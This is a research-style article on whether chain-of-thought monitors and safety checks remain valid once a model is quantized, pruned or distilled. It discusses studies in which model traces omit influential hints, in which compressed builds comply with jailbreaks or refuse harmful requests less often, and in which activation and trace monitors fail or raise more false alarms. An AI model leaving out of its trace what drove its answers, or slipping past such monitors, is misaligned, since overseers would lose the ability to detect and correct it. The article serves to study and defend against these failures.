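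Nemotron's rate is close to those of the two models nearest to it in total weights, ERNIE-4.5-21B (62.8%) and OLMo-3-7B-Think (56.9%). Nothing in the results suggests that pruning made its rate unusually low, but Young did not test its 12-billion-weight parent, which might have scored 60% or 85%. Among the released models, the NVIDIA report lists only an earlier version of the parent, from before it was trained to reason. Fireworks AI, a cloud company, has a product page, *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 12B v2*, for a 12-billion-weight model that can write a reasoning trace and may be the parent. Even a direct comparison with that model would mix the effect of pruning with the effects of later training.

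OpenAI stores GPT-OSS-120B's expert weights, which make up more than 90% of the total, in 4.25 bits each. This reduces the model's size to about 65 gigabytes, compared with about 234 at 16 bits. But OpenAI quantized these weights while training the model to reason, so the model could adapt to the rounding. Developers who compress a finished model usually round its weights without training it further, so it can't adapt.

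The 84.9% rate therefore shows that a model with 4-bit weights can acknowledge most of the hints that influence it, but it does not show that rounding a finished model's weights is harmless. GPT-OSS-120B also acknowledged only 16.7% of the hints that cited its own earlier answer. Its high overall rate may have more to do with OpenAI's decision to put no direct training pressure on the traces, so that developers could use them for monitoring. Comparing it with a full-precision version trained in the same way would show whether the 4-bit weights made any difference, but such a version may not exist.

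### What precision did the test actually use?

Young reached the models through OpenRouter, an online service. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, it normally chooses partly at random which company runs the model, favouring those with good prices, speed and reliability. Users can restrict their requests to certain levels of precision, but by default there is no restriction. The precision labels in OpenRouter's *PublicEndpointQuantization* range from 4-bit to 32-bit and include "unknown". These are the rules as of late 2026 and may have been different when Young ran the test.

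Nemotron's 60.9% could therefore include responses from copies that had been quantized further. Mixed precision could also make the test blame the hint for a change of answer it didn't cause. Suppose a 16-bit copy of a model answers A without the hint, and a 4-bit copy answers B with it. If the 4-bit copy would have answered B anyway, the test wrongly counts the hint as influential, and a trace that correctly leaves it out counts as unfaithful. Young set the models to always choose the most likely next token, but this doesn't prevent the error if the two answers come from different copies. To rule it out, researchers would have to run the models themselves, or fix both the provider and the precision.

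### Training small models on different data

If training matters as much as Young suggests, the same small model should become easier or harder to monitor depending on what it learns from. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) tested this with two small models, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B. Earlier studies had found that monitorability often improves early in reinforcement learning, even though the reward depends only on correct answers and format. Xiong and colleagues asked whether this improvement, the "free gift" of the title, always appears.

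The researchers trained some copies of each model on mathematics, code, science or instruction following (meeting requirements that a program can check), and others on a mixture. The table gives the highest average g-mean² each copy reached on a set of tests, most of which used misleading hints.

| Training data | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following only | 0.388 | 0.603 |
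| Mathematics, code and science | 0.420 | 0.542 |
| All four together | 0.500 | 0.633 |
| Mathematics, code and science, then instruction following | 0.566 | 0.639 |

Adding instruction following to the mixture helped both models. Teaching it last gave the best results, but those copies trained for 1,200 steps and the others for 800, so the longer training may have contributed. Training on science alone helped least, and it made Qwen3-4B harder to monitor on code questions than it was before training.

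Most of the gains came early. Scores on a subset of the tests rose by 0.06 to 0.17 within the first 300 steps, depending on the data, and by at most 0.09 after that. Xiong and colleagues took the best score within those 300 steps, which somewhat inflates the early gains by picking out lucky fluctuations. They also measured the later gains from that peak, which understates them.

Becoming more capable did not reliably make a model easier to monitor. Capability and monitorability were positively correlated on some subjects and negatively correlated on others, and the pattern differed between the two models. The distilled model became easier to monitor after training on instruction following alone, but its performance fell substantially. Training can therefore make two models of the same size differ a lot in monitorability.

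Xiong and colleagues also looked for what had changed inside the models, and found that models were usually easier to monitor when they were more certain of each next token and attended more to the prompt. Models were harder to monitor when their answers attended more to the trace. Hints are part of the prompt, so a model that attends closely to the prompt may mention them more often even if its answer doesn't depend more on its trace. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a false sense of monitorability.

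They tested for causal reliance by planting false conclusions in the traces, as in the earlier experiments. Copies of Qwen3-4B that were easier to monitor also tended to follow the planted conclusions more often on most tasks. For the distilled model, this pattern held in mathematics but was less consistent in other subjects. A high monitorability score is therefore weaker evidence of causal reliance in the distilled model.

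Raising the distilled model's response limit during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered its average score from 0.36 to 0.29, although its ability improved slightly. OpenAI's advice to let a small model think for longer applies to running the model after training. This result suggests that training a small model to write longer responses may not bring the same benefit.

### Why larger models looked less faithful in 2023

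In 2023, Lanham and colleagues reported that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks they studied. They measured causal reliance, meaning how often writing a trace changed the model's answer. Larger models can answer more questions without a trace, so their answers change less often. DeepSeek-R1 seems to settle on its answers to MMLU questions earlier than its students do for the same reason.

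OpenAI's results are consistent with this, since a larger model that does more computation per token may leave more out of its trace. Young's results don't contradict it, because they concern whether a model acknowledges a hint in its trace, and a large model can do that even when it hardly needed the trace to reach its answer. The size trend among R1-Distill models in the inserted-step test doesn't contradict it either, since that test does not isolate causal reliance on the trace.

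Monitorability also depends on how difficult the questions are. In the tests by Xiong and colleagues, it fell as logic puzzles grew larger, and it was lower on GPQA than on easier science questions. They suggest that a model given a problem beyond its ability may use a hint without clearly writing down how. Any given question is harder for a smaller model, so a smaller model may rely more on its trace than a larger one does and still be harder to monitor.

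OpenAI found a smaller model easier to monitor than a larger one when the smaller model reasoned for longer. But a developer who replaces a model with its compressed version usually gives it the same questions at the same reasoning effort.

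## Can monitoring results for the full model be carried over to its compressed version?

Monitoring results for a full model can't safely be applied to its compressed version without a new test, although the test will often find little change. Studies of answer quality and refusal mostly report small shifts after mild quantization, but some compressed copies changed a great deal while their quality scores held steady. This evidence is indirect, because no published study appears to have run the same trace monitor on a model before and after compression.

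### What monitoring assumes

Korbak and colleagues' case for monitoring rests on four assumptions: hard tasks force a model to reason in its trace, models tend to write out their intentions, people can read the text, and training hasn't pushed the trace to look good. An operator who deploys a compressed model also assumes that monitoring results for the full model hold for the compressed version.

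Quantization and pruning probably don't remove a model's need for a trace, and distilled models readily follow theirs. Compression is more likely to change whether a model writes out its intentions, since a distilled student copies whatever its teacher's traces mention, and a length penalty can remove admissions. The main risk from heavy quantization and pruning is that traces become harder to read. Rounding a finished model's weights puts no training pressure on its traces, but a student may inherit the effects of such pressure on its teacher.

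Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require hard reasoning. For harms that don't, a monitor depends entirely on the model's tendency to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to.

A readable trace is useful only if the monitor can judge it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had three language models check DeepSeek-14B's security analyses of computer code. The models saw the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. They labelled 42% of the analyses correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 53%. In one case, all three accepted a claim that null characters caused a buffer overflow, but two human reviewers rejected it.

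Li and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about monitoring should list the links the claim depends on and mark each as supported, unsupported or assumed. A developer who had tested only the full-precision model would have to mark its results as "assumed" for the 4-bit copy.

### Does behaviour change between builds?

In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) tests whether compression changes how often a model volunteers stereotypes. The benchmark consists of open-ended requests in eight languages. In one request, a landlord mentions that some late-paying tenants are students and others are middle-aged. A judge model decides whether each answer endorses a stereotype, and the score is the share of answers that do. Ferrara compares builds by their measured bits per weight, because a build labelled "4-bit" usually keeps some parts at higher precision.

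The table gives the results for Qwen3.6-27B. The main judge was Qwen3-8B, and the independent judge was Claude Sonnet 5.

| Build | Measured bits per weight | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Reasoning off, independent judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 5.24 | 4.2% | 2.3% | 23.8% |
| 2-bit | 2.79 | 5.3% | 2.3% | 26.7% |
| 1-bit | 1.13 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 26.6% |

Across the same builds, the model still refused about 98% of harmful requests and scored about 97% on a multiple-choice test of bias, so a developer who ran only those checks would have seen no change.

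But the rise from 4.2% to 7.8% is doubtful. The main judge comes from the same family as the tested model, and the independent judge found much higher rates that barely rose, so Ferrara calls the increase provisional. The 1-bit build is also a separately made model, not a rounded copy of the others. Ferrara writes that quantized models reach users "measurably more biased", but did not run this test at full precision, so we can't tell from these results how much stereotyping quantization added.

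Results from a separate set of prompts are better evidence of a shift. The share of responses classified as biased rose from 3.5% for the 4-bit build to 21.9% for the 2-bit build with Qwen3-8B as the judge, and from 13.5% to 23.0% with the independent judge.

Reasoning roughly halved the main judge's rates for Qwen but made almost no difference for Gemma-4-31B. Switching reasoning off to save money therefore removes the trace and, in some models, a restraint on the answers.

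Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found a more extreme case after fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples). Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on good advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Quantization is a different kind of change, but tests of a compressed model should still cover reasoning both on and off if users can choose between them.

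### Is the audited model the one people use?

*The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) argues that an evaluation is valid only for the exact version tested. Rules such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly rely on documented evaluations, but a developer may evaluate a model at full precision and release a much smaller build. Ferrara therefore wants evaluations to state the precision and configuration tested.

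In Ferrara's measurements, the mixed-precision builds kept 11% to 40% more bits than their labels implied, so the labels overstated compression. The article says that labels understate compression by a factor of 3 to 14, but that factor is how much smaller the builds were than the 16-bit original. The article's argument still holds, because a label such as "4-bit" does not identify a specific build.

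One reply is that most measured shifts are small. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) had a judge rate answers from Qwen2.5-7B on a seven-point scale. The 4-bit version matched the original to within 0.3 points, a margin Kaplan had chosen in advance. The 3-bit version lost 0.5 points on English prose and 1.1 on multi-step mathematics. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested builds of six models in two popular formats, Q4_K_M and Q5_K_M. Using a judge model to score refusals, Kadadekar found that no build's refusal rate changed by more than 2.7 percentage points.

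But Kadadekar also found large changes in other formats. Of 45 quantized builds, 10 refused harmful requests 11 to 68 points less often, while their quality scores improved or fell by no more than about 2 points. Seven of the 10 were 4-bit builds made with AWQ or GPTQ. Under AWQ, a Llama model with 1 billion weights refused harmful requests 62 points less often, while its quality score rose by 8 points.

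Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, shows why such changes are hard to predict. At 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), down from 45.0%. It also refused harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks more often. Qwen2.5-3B became less safe on a different test. When Kaya supplied the opening words of a compliant reply, it continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. A third model showed no significant change in either test.

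Kaya tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have had this effect by shuffling the rounding errors or replacing them with random noise. On average, these versions behaved much like the original models. Reversing the sign of the real errors seemed to shift behaviour in the opposite direction. Halving the errors barely changed Llama's ability to predict ordinary text, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks was still 5.8 points lower. The direction of the change therefore seems to depend on the particular rounding errors, and a routine quality check could miss the change.

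Results can differ even for the same model and compression method. Kaya's AWQ build of Llama-3.2-3B showed no clear shift, while the refusal rate on harmful requests fell 23 points in Kadadekar's. The two studies used different prompts, which may explain part of the gap. Small average shifts suggest that a typical mildly compressed build changes little, but an operator can't use them to determine whether a particular build is an exception.

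### What happened to monitors that read activations

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) is the closest direct test of a fixed monitor. Duan trained monitors on two models to detect, for example, harmful requests or personal information, then applied them unchanged to updated versions of the same models. The monitors were simple classifiers based on a model's internal activity, not its trace.

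Duan scored each classifier by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. After quantization, the AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of 840 cases. It fell that much in 43% of cases after fine-tuning, and in 54% when the fine-tuning started from a quantized model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast between quantization and fine-tuning.

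This is reassuring for models that developers only quantize, but less so for pruned models that they go on to train. A distilled student often has a different internal layout, so it would need a new classifier. Duan's main tests also used the model's state at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything, so they can't show whether a quantized model still writes down what a trace monitor is meant to detect.

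An alarm threshold set on the full model may not work on the compressed one, even if the AUC stays the same. If compression raised every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC would not change, but more of the harmless cases would cross the old threshold.

### Longer traces and false alarms

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless traces from the parent. If false alarms arise independently along the text, the rate for traces k times as long is

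false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − 0.01)^k

The worst case in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* was a small model whose traces on competition-style mathematics became 4.5 times as long at 3 bits. With k = 4.5, the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to about 4.4%, so an operator with 10,000 harmless requests a day would get about 440 false alarms instead of 100. If traces grew by only 7%, the rate would rise to 1.07%.

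The formula assumes independence, which is only roughly true. A monitor that has passed a sentence once will probably pass it again, so a trace that loops may cause fewer false alarms than predicted.

To bring the rate back to 1%, the operator would have to make the threshold stricter, until a stretch as long as the parent's trace set off a false alarm only 0.22% of the time. The monitor would then miss some real misbehaviour that the old threshold caught. Korbak and colleagues point out that a high false-alarm rate can be acceptable when having the model try again takes little compute, but very long traces increase the compute needed for each new attempt.

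A single monitorability score could hide a rise in false alarms. If the monitor catches 80% of bad traces before and after compression but false alarms more than quadruple, g-mean² could fall only from 0.79 to 0.76.

### How many answers would a test need?

Suppose the parent acknowledges 90% of the hints that influence it and the compressed version 86.6%. The gap of 3.4 points matches the average fall in the hint score of quantized chat models, a related measure. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, the number of hint-influenced answers needed from each model is

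n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.90 and p₂ = 0.866, this gives about 1,400. The software library *evalci* (2026) does the same kind of calculation and includes a simulation for cases where the two models tend to get the same items wrong.

The test takes about 3,100 hinted questions per model if hints sway 45% of answers, and 5,600 if they sway 25%. Across Young's 12 models, hints swayed between 20.2% and 44.6% of answers. The average was 856 swayed answers per model, enough at best to reliably detect a drop of about 4.4 points from 90%.

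A test that finds no significant difference between the two models doesn't establish that they are equivalent, because it may have been too small to detect one. Kaplan's study of output quality avoided this problem by setting the largest acceptable difference in advance and checking that the whole margin of error fell within it. By a similar calculation, ruling out a fall of 3.4 percentage points requires about 960 influenced answers per model if the true rate is 90% for both.

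### A before-and-after test

A sound test would give both models the same questions and compare their answers question by question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this because some questions are harder for every model, and pairing the answers removes that source of noise. If the two models' rates of acknowledging the hint had a question-level correlation of 0.5, the number of answers needed would fall from 1,400 to about 700, but the hint would have to sway both models on each of those questions.

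Kaya's jailbreak test is an example of such a comparison. Of 400 prompts, 54 got a compliant answer only from the original Llama model and 13 only from the 4-bit version. The other 333 had the same outcome on both models, so they don't help show the direction of the change. If quantization had no overall effect, the 67 prompts with different outcomes should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 54 to 13 would almost never happen by chance.

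Each model should answer every question several times. In Miller's worked example, going from one answer per question to two cut the variance of the average score by a third, and going from one to four cut it by half. Further repeats help less because they don't reduce the noise from the choice of questions. Miller also advises against making a model's answers less random to get steadier results, since this can change its behaviour. The test should use the settings users will have.

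Repeated runs of the full model also show how much results vary when the model hasn't changed. Kaya used an 8-bit build as a second check on this variation. The build changed the judge's verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts, depending on the model, but caused no significant shift in the overall rate, so a few changed verdicts are not evidence of harm.

The monitor and its instructions should stay the same. Kaplan points out that a judge's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison if they affect both versions equally. But longer traces or a student's new writing style can make the biases unequal, so people should check some verdicts, especially where the two models differ. In Kaya's test with supplied opening words, Qwen2.5-3B's shift was 19.4 points by human labels, three times the judge's estimate, though with a wide margin of error. Many replies hit the length limit just as they began to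 comply, and the judge often counted these as harmless.

With the monitor fixed, the tester should first apply the old threshold to the compressed model, which shows how the monitor would perform without adjustment. They should then use harmless traces from outside the test to choose a new threshold that restores the original false-alarm rate. Comparing the detection rate at that threshold with the original model's rate separates a loss of information from a shift in scores. The tester should also report how many traces never finish.

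### Who would run the test?

The developer of an open model can't test every copy, because anyone with the weights can quantize them. Kaya notes that third parties often make 4-bit copies with a single command. These third parties may have no monitor and little reason to build one. A company that hosts the model knows which build it runs, but its customers may not. Young, for example, does not list precision among the details saved for each response, so nobody could use Young's acknowledgement rates as a baseline for a particular build.

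The operator who relies on the monitor has the strongest reason to run the test, and the cost need not be prohibitive. If each model answers 3,100 to 5,600 questions with and without a hint, comparing the two models takes about 12,400 to 22,400 responses, not counting repeats. Young collected 41,832 responses and paid $48.99 for Claude Sonnet 4 to judge 10,276 of them. At that price, judging 2,800 influenced answers would cost about $13, though generating long traces would cost extra.

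Developers could make this easier by publishing their test questions, the parent's traces, and the monitor's instructions and threshold. A third party would then only have to run its own build, preferably after reproducing some of the parent's results with the same software. Korbak and colleagues already ask developers to publish monitorability results and consider them when deciding what to deploy. For compression, that could mean testing the most widely used builds and choosing 8 bits over 4 when a monitor does worse on the 4-bit build.

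A quick first check could help decide which builds need the full test. Kadadekar built one that measures how much the wording of a model's refusals changes after quantization. It flagged all 10 builds that had become less safe without losing quality, and cleared 23 of the 45 builds. But Kadadekar tuned the check on those same builds and warns that other setups would need new settings. Nobody has built an equivalent for reasoning traces.
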